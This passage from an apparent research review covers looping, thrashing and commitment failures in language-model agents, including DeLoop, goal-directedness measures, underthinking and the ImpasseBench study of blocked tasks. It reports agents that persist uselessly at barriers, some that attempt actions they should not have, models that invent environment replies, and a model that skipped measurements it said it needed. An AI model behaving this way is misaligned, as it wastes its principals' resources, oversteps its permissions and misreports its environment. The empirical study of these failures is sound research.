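| Summary with a warning about past actions | 54.0 | 24.0 | 14.12 |
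| Summary with a ledger of past actions | 62.7 | 23.3 | 15.51 |
| Summary with a ledger of instructions | 50.0 | 27.0 | 12.40 |
| Claude-style summary | 50.3 | 26.3 | 13.67 |
| LangChain-style summary | 51.7 | 26.3 | 13.25 |
| Memory that retrieves old steps | 42.7 | 27.7 | 13.34 |
| ACON compressor | 46.3 | 29.3 | 14.84 |
| LLMLingua-2 compressor | 46.7 | 23.7 | 14.48 |
| Clipping to the latest rounds | 37.0 | 28.3 | 12.17 |
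| Cutting off old history | 65.3 | 18.0 | 16.05 |
| **Controls during the run** | | | |
| Refusing repeated calls | 46.7 | 25.3 | 14.71 |
| Self-critique when stuck | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.62 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7 | 23.7 | 14.85 |
| Ending the run when stuck | 57.3 | 21.7 | 13.08 |
| More random choices (temperature 0.7) | 63.3 | 29.3 | 16.99 |
| Penalty on repeated words | 65.7 | 29.0 | 16.85 |
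| **Other training** | | | |
| Preferring actions from successful runs | 34.7 | 25.7 | 10.99 |
| Imitating successful runs | 42.7 | 21.3 | 10.61 |
| Imitating runs with full history | 43.7 | 26.3 | 11.52 |
| Loop pairs chosen by task outcome | 22.3 | 25.7 | 8.10 |
| Reward for matching the correct action | 52.7 | 25.0 | 14.23 |
| Penalty for each looping action | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.39 |
| **DeLoop** | | | |
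| DeLoop, 8,000 CodeGym pairs | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.67 |
| DeLoop-Mix, with pairs from other tasks | 10.1 | 30.3 | 5.94 |

When the harness refused repeated calls, the repeat rate included the calls it blocked. Only 5.7 per cent of the calls that ran were repeats, but the agent proposed repeats as often as before.

DeLoop worked mainly by making the looping action unlikely. In one training run, the average log-probability of looping actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred actions fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. The preferred actions also mattered, since replacing them with random actions from the same history left the loop rate at 41.9 per cent. Imitating the preferred actions without contrasting them with the looping ones left it at 37.7 per cent.

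### Fewer loops without more success

DeLoop cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate more than ninefold, but its success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell about threefold, from 38.5 to 12.9 per cent, and its success rate rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. If loops cause failure, it is puzzling that success rose less for the model whose loop rate fell more.

Loops may have kept the larger model from completing tasks it could solve, whereas the smaller one may have looped on tasks it would have failed anyway. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. With its full history, the 32B model solved 46.7 per cent of tasks, so compression had lowered its success rate by 9.0 points and training recovered 7.1 of them. For the 8B model, the extra steps in looping runs seem to have achieved little. On 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, the trained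 and untrained models both succeeded in 30.1 per cent of runs, but the untrained model took 13.0 steps instead of 2.7.

The actions that replaced looping in the 8B model also support this. Chen and colleagues took 250 histories that ended just before a loop and compared the model's next action before and after training. The looping action fell from 15.6 to 6.0 per cent of choices, but the recorded way out of the loop did not become more common. Submitting a final answer rose from 3.6 to 24.0 per cent, so the training had largely replaced repeating with stopping. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7 per cent, but the agent stopped after 1.6 steps on average and success dropped to 19.3 per cent.

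Chen and colleagues prove that some models can only loop less by doing less. After compression, let every action the model takes have at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat, given what the model can see. If it makes at most $\varepsilon$ looping actions per task on average, the expected number of actions $W$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If a quarter of a model's actions are always repeats, it can take only two actions per task while averaging half a looping action. To take more without looping more, it has to get better at telling repeats from new actions. The trained 8B model did get better at this, with the share of its repeated calls that returned something new rising from 29.9 to 69.8 per cent. It looped less at every stage of a run, so shorter runs do not explain the whole reduction in looping.

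Two other results count against the obvious answer, though. Training the 8B model only on pairs from other environments raised its success to 31.3 per cent while the loop rate stayed at 55.3 per cent, and making its choices more random raised both success and looping. So the 8B model could solve more of these tasks than it usually did, even without looping less.

The other result comes from Qwen3-14B. Training it on 2,331 pairs from its own runs cut its loop rate from 42.9 to 12.3 per cent and raised its success rate from 45.1 to 52.3 per cent. Training it on the 8B model's 8,000 pairs cut loops further, to 9.3 per cent, but left success at 44.3 per cent, so reducing loops was not enough to raise success. It is hard to say why the results differed, because the two sets of pairs differ in both size and source. The larger models may have gained from learning better next actions as well as from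 looping less.

Comparing runs does not show whether looping causes failure either. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 per cent of its looping runs and 12 per cent of the others, but a hard task can cause both looping and failure. Loops do cause failure when they use steps or context that the agent would otherwise have used to make progress. The 32B model's compressed runs averaged under 14 steps against a limit of 30 turns, so running out of turns is unlikely to explain most of its failures. A more direct test would delete each repeated call and let the model choose again without using a turn. The blocker in the table does not do this, because every refused call still uses a turn.

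### Model size and confidence

*TIDE* (2026) measured loops in a wider range of models and defined them differently. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, and a loop is an immediate repeat of the same cycle. The loop ratio is the share of actions that belong to loops. If an agent on a grid moves left, right, left and right, the first two moves are a cycle and the last two are a loop, so the loop ratio is 50 per cent.

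The table shows the loop ratio as a percentage for some of the models. The tasks are stacking blocks, crossing a grid with holes, solving number puzzles, doing household chores and shopping online.

| Task | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 15.8 | 1.0 | 28.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| FrozenLake | 32.0 | 37.7 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
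| Sudoku | 22.5 | 4.2 | 34.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| ALFWorld | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| WebShop | 36.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Larger models usually looped less, but on FrozenLake the Qwen3 instruct models were an exception, as was Llama, whose 70B model looped more than its 8B model. Thinking did not reliably prevent loops, even though it had prevented self-conditioning in the running-sum task. On BlocksWorld, the 4B thinking model looped more than its non-thinking counterpart but solved 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 40 per cent. *TIDE* found that FrozenLake tasks with many loops tended to go badly, but some with few or no loops went badly too.

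*TIDE* attributes most loops to overconfidence, because the models' action entropy was lower on looping steps. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible actions:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

Entropy is near zero when one action has almost all the probability. But a model can be almost certain to choose an action without predicting that the action will work. Low entropy during a loop may also result from the loop, since a history full of one action makes that action the most likely continuation.

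### An experiment with false observations

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found that an agent sometimes did better when it received false information. The agent had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that can block one another depending on their positions. It could not see these dependencies and had to discover them by trying to move the parts. On a real robot, OpenAI's o1 solved 80 per cent of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts' positions. It took 11 steps with the images and 15 with the description, although there were only ten trials of each kind.

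They suspected that misreading the images had helped. To test this, they ran GPT-4o on a simulated lockbox and, after some of its actions, told it the opposite of what had happened. When all the reports were true, the agent solved 23.3 per cent of trials. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that level when 40 per cent of the reports were false, and fell when more were false.

Loops followed the reverse pattern. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions appeared twice in a trial. They found loops in about 80 per cent of trials with true reports, and the figure was about 26 per cent lower at the best noise level. When a part does not move, a true report repeats the same description, and the model may respond with the same action. A false report changes the description, which may prompt the model to try something else.

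The experimenters controlled the noise, so the higher success rate is good evidence that noise helped this agent. The role of loops is less certain. A trial ends when the agent succeeds, so successful trials are shorter and leave less time for any sequence to recur. Success could therefore have reduced the loops, instead of fewer loops leading to success. Both models are also old, and the experimenters say newer ones may behave differently.

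### How choices narrow before a loop

Duan, Shieh and colleagues found in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* that a model's entropy starts to fall tens to hundreds of turns before it begins to repeat itself, so its growing certainty is not just a result of the repetition. They compared a sliding window of recent turns with runs that did not loop, and a statistical test detected the difference early enough to serve as a warning. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found a similar warning sign within a single answer, in a reasoning model's internal activity about 1,500 tokens before its text starts to repeat. Once the repetition starts, the repeated words receive more and more of the model's attention, which makes the loop hard to leave.

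Early narrowing makes it less likely that low entropy is just a by-product of the repeats, but it doesn't explain why the narrowing happens. A model may narrow its choices because it can't come up with other actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites another explanation from research on reasoning models, that a model avoids a correct but harder action and takes an easier one. That would be closer to a commitment failure if the model could have carried out the harder action.

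Duan and colleagues cut the loop rate of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B from 13.7 to 8.2 per cent by making the choice of action more random, and to 9.6 per cent by summarising the history. In *DeLoop*, both were associated with more loops. Timing may explain the difference. Duan and colleagues tied both remedies to the warning signal, whereas the *DeLoop* harness summarised whenever the history grew too long and kept the randomness fixed for the whole run. A summary can remove repetitive history that draws the model into a loop, but it can also remove the record that would have kept the model from looping.

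*Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses a rise in entropy as the sign that an agent is breaking down. This entropy measures how varied the agent's recent tool calls were, not how uncertain the model was about the next one. An agent that switches aimlessly between searching, reading and writing scores high even if the model is nearly certain of each choice, while an agent that repeats a single search scores zero. The measure is therefore better at detecting thrashing than simple loops.

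### Near-repeats and other environments

Most of these experiments count only exact repeats, so they miss much of what people mean by an agent going in circles. Chen and colleagues also looked for near-repeats, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. With the full history, near-repeats occurred in 75.7 per cent of runs and were more common in runs that succeeded, so many were probably sensible exploration. Switching from one argument to another and straight back, which is closer to thrashing, occurred in only 3.3 per cent of runs, but the odds of failure in those runs were about three times as high. Agents in CodeGym have little to build and then undo, so thrashing may be more common in ordinary programming.

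The results also come mostly from open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters working on artificial tasks. Compressing at 4,096 tokens is severe, and a harness with a larger window would lose records less often. When Chen and colleagues tested their trained models on other tasks, training reduced loops more consistently than it improved success. On a web research test, DeLoop-Mix cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 22.4 to 1.2 per cent but left its accuracy unchanged. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, loops fell from 73.7 to 40.9 per cent of runs, and success fell from 7.0 to 5.8 per cent. But on household chores, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33.6 to 42.5 per cent after training on CodeGym alone.

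All of these experiments limited how long a run could last, but real harnesses sometimes don't. *When Agents Do Not Stop* searched 6,549 agent projects and found 68 places where the program could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. In one, the code repeatedly requested a plan from the model until it could read the reply. Training the model to avoid repeats would not fix that code, because the program makes the repeated call.

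## Controlled experiments: abilities that agents have but do not use

An agent that fails a task may have done all it could, or it may have left some of its abilities unused. To tell which, researchers have to measure what the agent can do and compare that with what it did. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) was the first direct attempt to do this. It defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal.

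### Measuring effort against ability

The measure compares a model's average score with the score from acting at random and the score the model would get if it used its abilities in full.

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{S_{\text{actual}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average from choosing actions at random, and $S_{\text{full}}$ is the best average an agent with the model's abilities could reach. A result of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

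In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15.0 cm and the best pair averages 17.5 cm. Because the model measures blocks imperfectly, its towers would average 17.0 cm at full effort. They actually average 16.2 cm, so its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.6. A weaker model that could manage only 16.2 cm at full effort would score 1 for reaching the same average height.

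Nobody can observe the full-effort score directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing each sub-task separately and combining the results in a simulation. In their tower task, blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall and the model can measure them any number of times. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, so a reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and an average of four readings by about 0.4 cm.

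In the separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block, and the researchers record its error. The simulation takes the blocks from a tower task, adds one of these recorded errors to each true height, and picks the two blocks that now seem tallest. The full-effort score is the average true height of these pairs over 10,000 rounds. The other tasks follow the same method.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
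|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it, while some actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text appears | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
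| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

A model's full-effort score can understate its ability, because the model also decides when to stop measuring in the separate test and may stop too soon. A model that is equally careless in both settings could therefore score 1 for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short sub-tasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks.

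### Less careful measuring inside a larger task

Most of the eight models tested fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most then built worse towers than they could have, which suggests that their rough heights weren't enough to pick the right blocks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each. It then built a poor tower without taking them. This looks like a commitment failure, because the model had identified the missing step and could have carried it out with a command it had just used five times.

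The falling-tower test measures whether a model tries again after a setback. The model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a height the experimenters chose, and the model can then stop or start over. In one run the tower fell at 11 blocks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rebuilt it to the full 15. Models more willing to rebuild also tended to score higher on goal-directedness, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. Stopping is harder to interpret than measuring too little, because the message after the collapse gave strong winds as the cause and offered stopping as an option. A model that stopped may have taken this as permission or expected the next tower to fall too.

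The number of measurements in the single-block test gave a similar ranking. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measuring command, which looks like persistence if one only counts measurements. Everitt and colleagues therefore compared medians, which a few very long runs hardly affect. In the main tasks, they excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This rarely affected the larger models, but the scores are weak evidence about agents that loop until they reach a limit.

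Adding "Really go for it" to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, and telling the model that its answer did not matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of its estimated full-effort score. The encouraging sentence contains no information about blocks or measuring, so the model was already able to build the better towers.

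All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers also tried thinking models but dropped them because they often invented the environment's replies. Studies of newer models have used other measures to examine the question.

### When the agent's map is wrong

An agent with a mistaken picture of its environment can act badly even when it makes the right choice given that picture. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to read that picture from inside the model. Their agent, running on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. From behaviour alone, the agent might seem to pursue its goal less reliably on larger grids.

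The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict what is on each square from the model's internal activations. The better type of probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. The researchers used its predictions as an approximate map for each step and worked out which moves would have been optimal if the map were accurate.

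On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Those moves look more like mistakes about the grid than departures from the goal. The share was 88.4 per cent on grids with few obstacles but 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes.

These figures probably overstate how many errors a wrong map explains. The agent has only four possible moves, and more than one can be optimal, so some wrong moves will fit a wrong map by chance. Across all moves, the decoded map also matched the agent's choices slightly less often than the real grid did. Changing activations in single layers, at the points where the probes read the map, did not change the agent's moves. The map may therefore be present in the activations without guiding the moves.

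In another experiment, they placed a key on grids that had no door. The agent reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. This fault is harder to blame on a lack of ability, since the agent nearly always reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

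When part of the grid was hidden, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning effort did not help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and revisited dead ends, and it reasoned mostly about its current position and little about its past moves. This behaviour resembles thrashing, but the researchers could not tell whether it came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness, and they left hidden grids out of the main study.

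### Leaving a good idea too soon

The closest experimental evidence on thrashing comes from thinking models that switch between approaches while solving a problem. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) define underthinking as abandoning a promising line of reasoning too soon. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, models such as DeepSeek-R1 switched approaches 418 per cent more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

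Frequent switching could also mean that the model does not understand the problem and has no good idea to pursue. To check, Wang and colleagues split each wrong answer into separate lines of reasoning, which they call thoughts. They gave each thought to two other models, together with the correct answer, and asked whether it could lead there. More than 70 per cent of wrong answers contained at least one thought that passed. The researchers then measured how much of each wrong answer came after the first such thought:

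$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L_i - P_i}{L_i}$$

$U$ is the underthinking score, $N$ is the number of wrong answers, $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $P_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first promising thought. If there is no such thought, $P_i = L_i$ and the answer adds nothing to the score. In one example, the first thought was promising and ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the score was 0.946.

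The 70 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judging models wrongly passed about 18 per cent of incorrect thoughts in a test of the method. If these errors were independent, an answer with six incorrect thoughts would have a 70 per cent chance ($1 - 0.818^6$) of containing at least one that passed. The errors may not be independent, but many wrong answers contain far more than six thoughts.

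A better test is to make the model switch less and see whether it solves more problems. Wang and colleagues did this without retraining, by lowering the probability of words such as "alternatively" near the start of each thought:

$$\hat{z}_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v} - \alpha & \text{if } v \in \hat{V} \text{ and } t < \Psi + \beta \\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_{t,v}$ is the score from which the model calculates the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, $\hat{V}$ is the set of switching words, and $\Psi$ is the position where the current thought began. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$, the odds of a switching word are about 20 times lower for the first 600 tokens of a thought.

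*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tried the same penalty on other models. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Model | Without penalty | With penalty | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3 | 44.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4 | 64.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 74.8 | Wang and colleagues |
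| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 31.3 | Zhang, Wu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5 | 30.4 | Peng and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4 | 62.5 | Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 58.3 | Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 67.5 | Peng and colleagues |

The penalty gives the model no new knowledge, so where it raised accuracy, the model could already solve more problems than it did. But the gains were mostly small. With the penalty, DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than half as many switching words, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so most of its switches probably did not cause its failures. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway reduced switching only slightly and lowered accuracy to 72.4 per cent.

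### Knowing which idea to keep

A uniform penalty discourages useful switches as well as harmful ones. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a harsher method that almost eliminates words such as "wait" from the whole answer cut R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy from 60.4 to 49.2 per cent. As in Tileworld, persistence helps only if the agent can still tell when to reconsider.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues had a separate model score each idea when the main model abandoned it. If the score was above 0.7, their software returned to the end of that idea and added a prompt to explore it further, up to three times per problem. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 20.0 to 36.7 per cent. Adding the prompt whenever the model abandoned an idea, regardless of its score but with the same limit, lowered accuracy to 18.9 per cent.

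The size of this gain is doubtful. On AIME 2024, the method raised the same model's accuracy from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent with a threshold of 0.70, but only to 30.0 per cent with 0.69 or 0.71. For the 32B model in that family, both neighbouring thresholds gave lower accuracy than not using the method. The paper describes the method's AIME scores as averages over 32 answers per problem, but they all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which would be an odd coincidence for such averages. Even a reliable gain would not show that the model had merely lacked persistence, because the ideas to pursue were selected using the scoring model.

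Peng and colleagues trained models to make this judgement. They took ideas that a model had abandoned and had it continue each one with switching words suppressed. If the continuation reached the correct answer, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to what it had originally written after switching. Average accuracy over four tests rose by 1.85 to 4 points, depending on the model, and answers became 19 to 35 per cent shorter.

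Training a model to stick with good ideas need not make it worse at abandoning bad ones. When the researchers made the models start from a wrong first thought, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered in 20.3 per cent of cases after training, up from 13.2 per cent before, and Qwen3-8B recovered in 26.6 per cent, up from 23.5 per cent.

The continuations show that the model could have finished some of the ideas it dropped. But not every such switch was a commitment failure, because the researchers knew the correct answer and the model did not. If the model had no good reason to trust an idea, dropping it was reasonable, even though it turned out to be a mistake. Switching within an answer also uses only time and tokens, while an agent that switches between repairs can damage files. It is uncertain how far these results apply to agents.

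### Consistent and random errors

If an agent fails a task in the same way every time, it may lack an ability or reliably aim at the wrong thing. If it fails only sometimes, it can evidently succeed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these cases by running models at least 30 times on each task and dividing their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

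Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. For coding tasks, each run's result is the list of tests that the agent's program passes. Take a single test that an agent passes with probability $p$. Its error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

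An agent that never fixes the shipping bug therefore scores 0, and one that fixes it in nine runs out of ten scores 0.9. These scores support an objection in the online post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that a model which makes almost no errors can still count as highly incoherent, because the measure describes the kind of errors that remain and not how many there are.

Neither the consistent nor the random part of an agent's errors corresponds neatly to commitment. Stopping early is a consistent fault if the agent always stops before running the last test, even when it could easily run it, and a random one if it stops early in three runs out of ten. Random errors can also come from limited ability, as when a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and slips somewhere in a long task. If a large part of the error is random, the agent sometimes succeeds, but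 its failures could come from lapses in commitment or from an unreliable skill.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more random as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared runs on the same task. On SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, errors were more random in runs with more actions than the median, although longer and shorter runs had similar average scores. The shorter runs tended to fail the same tests each time, while the longer ones varied more in which tests they failed.

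The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the results on multiple-choice questions. A short argument may support only one or two of the answers, while a longer one can make more of them seem plausible. The extra randomness would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

Greater ability did not reliably make errors less random. On easy questions, a smaller share of the larger Qwen3 models' error was random, but on the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably. Because these models were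 trained on only one objective, the result favours a capability explanation for at least some erratic behaviour.

### Is combining abilities an ability of its own?

The main objection to Everitt and colleagues' measure is that a model may be good at every part of a task and still be unable to combine them. The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows how the measure could mislead in such cases. The errors there came from combining two easy skills. A simulation based on the separate skills would predict nearly perfect totals, so the measure would give those models a low goal-directedness score, even though the task gave them no obvious way to save effort.

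*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes failures in long reasoning to a lack of capability, specifically limits in the model's attention capacity. To test whether a long context explained their own results, Everitt and colleagues led Gemini models through the sub-tasks one at a time without clearing the context. The models generally did better than on the full task, and often about as well as when they did each sub-task separately. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception on some tasks, but for the other Gemini models, context length alone does not explain most of the shortfall on the full task.

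But the guided version also included instructions on what to do next. In the full task, the model must keep track of the final goal, decide how precise each measurement must be, and measure again when its estimates are too rough. Managing a task like this may be a separate ability. In the logs, models nearly always understood the general approach, but some needed a hint that their first arrangement of blocks might not be the best.

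The strength of the objection depends on which action was missing. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. They may have struggled to do both at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro's missing measurements are harder to explain this way, because taking another measurement required only a familiar command and the model had already written that it should take one. It may have been following another goal, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep their answers short, which can conflict with careful measuring.

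The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests restating the relevant goal or information just before the agent makes its decision. By the post's reasoning, if the agent then acts correctly, the information had lost its influence as the context grew. But a reminder might also work as encouragement. Comparing it with a sentence such as "Really go for it", placed at the same point, would help separate these effects. If only the reminder helped, the agent had probably lost track of something it needed. If both helped equally, the agent was already able to do the step and needed only encouragement.

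## Controlled experiments: stopping when the task is blocked or finished

An agent may use its abilities well and still stop at the wrong time. The theory of commitment allows an agent to drop a goal once it believes the goal is impossible or already achieved, so a fair test has to establish what the agent had learned when it stopped or carried on. In *Knowing When to Stop*, the source of the locked-folder case, Chen, Zhao and colleagues do this with ImpasseBench, a test that marks the step at which an agent has seen enough to know it is blocked.

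### When has the agent seen enough?

The researchers took 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced one fault at a time into the tasks' environment. The twelve faults fall into four groups that call for different responses.

| Group | Faults | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | 6 | The agent cannot write to the source folder | Try permitted remedies, then say that it needs outside help |
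| Limit on checking | 3 | The agent cannot read the tests | Save the repair and report it as unverified |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The connection fails twice, then recovers | Retry and carry on |
| No bug | 1 | The code already works | Say so and change nothing |

An agent fails on the temporary faults if it gives up at its first error, and on the persistent barriers if it never gives up. Each run had a limit of 80 steps, which was nearly always enough for ordinary work, since 98.5 per cent of runs with a temporary fault or no fault ended within it.

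For each fault, a card that the agent never sees lists the evidence an agent needs. With a locked folder, the agent must have had an edit refused, and must also have seen who owns the folder or failed to change its permissions. With a missing library, it must have tried to install the library and failed. With a lost connection, it must have had three failures in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two. A program compares the card with every action and result, and marks the step

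$$t^* = \min\{t : q_b(H_t) = 1\}$$

Here $H_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $b$ is the fault, and $q_b$ changes from 0 to 1 once the history contains everything on the card.

An agent hands off prematurely if it stops at a persistent barrier before $t^*$ or gives up on a temporary fault without retrying. It over-persists if it keeps making calls at a persistent barrier after $t^*$.

The marked step shows what the agent's history contained, but not whether the model drew the right conclusion from it. The experimenters also chose the thresholds, and a fourth attempt to restore a lost connection is not obviously a mistake, though dozens more are harder to defend.

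### What agents did with the evidence

The study covers eight models and 19,371 trajectories. In half of them, the agent had only the basic tools. When these runs met persistent barriers, 98.6 per cent gathered enough evidence, on average by about step 7.5. Even so, 33.5 per cent continued until the budget ran out. The average run made 38.9 more tool calls after $t^*$, and only 20.3 per cent ended within ten steps of it. Some blocked agents also attempted actions they should not have.

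In the other half, the agent had an extra tool that ends the run and sends a person a ticket describing the problem. Budget exhaustion fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and calls after $t^*$ fell from 38.9 to 17.5. (The starting figure is 34.0, not 33.5, because this comparison leaves out tasks where the agent missed the evidence in either version.) The table shows how much the models differed at the persistent barriers.

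| Model | Ran to the limit, basic tools (%) | Ran to the limit, with help tool (%) | Calls after $t^*$, basic tools | Change in calls with help tool | Asked for help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | −6.8 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 | −8.9 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 0.5 | 56.2 | −42.4 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8 | 12.2 | 59.5 | −30.4 | 82.0 |
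| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 25.8 | 66.0 | −30.4 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1 | 13.8 | 67.9 | −45.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 21.9 | −4.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | −0.9 | 19.7 |

Skill at repairing code does not explain these differences. Haiku solved 59.8 per cent of the tasks that had no faults, and the smaller Qwen model solved 43.1 per cent. When blocked, Haiku nearly always ran to the limit, while the Qwen model almost never did.

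The models also over-persisted in different ways. When the agent lost its connection early in the run, 79.3 per cent of Kimi's calls after $t^*$ repeated an earlier one, compared with 5.9 per cent of Haiku's. Kimi was mostly looping, while Haiku kept changing its requests. The help tool cut Haiku's average number of calls after $t^*$ in these runs from 74.0 to 3.0, but Kimi still averaged 44.8, mostly repeats.

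### Did the agents only need permission to stop?

Agents reached $t^*$ at almost exactly the same step with and without the help tool, so the tool changed what they did after diagnosing the fault, not how well they diagnosed it. Their tickets also suggest that they understood the problem. An automated judge found that 99.7 per cent fully stated what was blocked, though 35.7 per cent described the agent's own progress only in part. Haiku, Kimi and the two Gemini models could evidently recognise an impasse in most cases, so their persistence without the tool looks more like a commitment failure than a capability failure.

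The basic tools already let an agent end the run honestly by marking its work as unverified, so these models may have lacked more than permission to stop. The help tool also came with an instruction to use it for lasting faults that the agent could not fix. That instruction may have worked as permission, as a rule about when to stop, or as a hint that such faults might occur. Giving agents the instruction without the tool would help separate these effects, but the study did not do this.

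Making it easier to stop occasionally led agents to stop too early. In ten of 816 runs with the temporary connection fault, agents with the help tool asked for help without having written any repair, although the connection would have recovered. Nine of the ten were runs of GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra did this in 9 of the 15 runs where the editing tool failed first and in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. Its success rate on the temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 per cent, although the drop could be due to chance.

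The help tool made almost no difference when the reported bug did not exist. Agents responded correctly in 10.7 per cent of these runs without it and 11.5 per cent with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its budget in 54.9 per cent of the runs with basic tools. Many of these failures may come from a false belief, since an agent that still believes the bug exists has no reason to report that it is absent.

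### Models that did not ask for help

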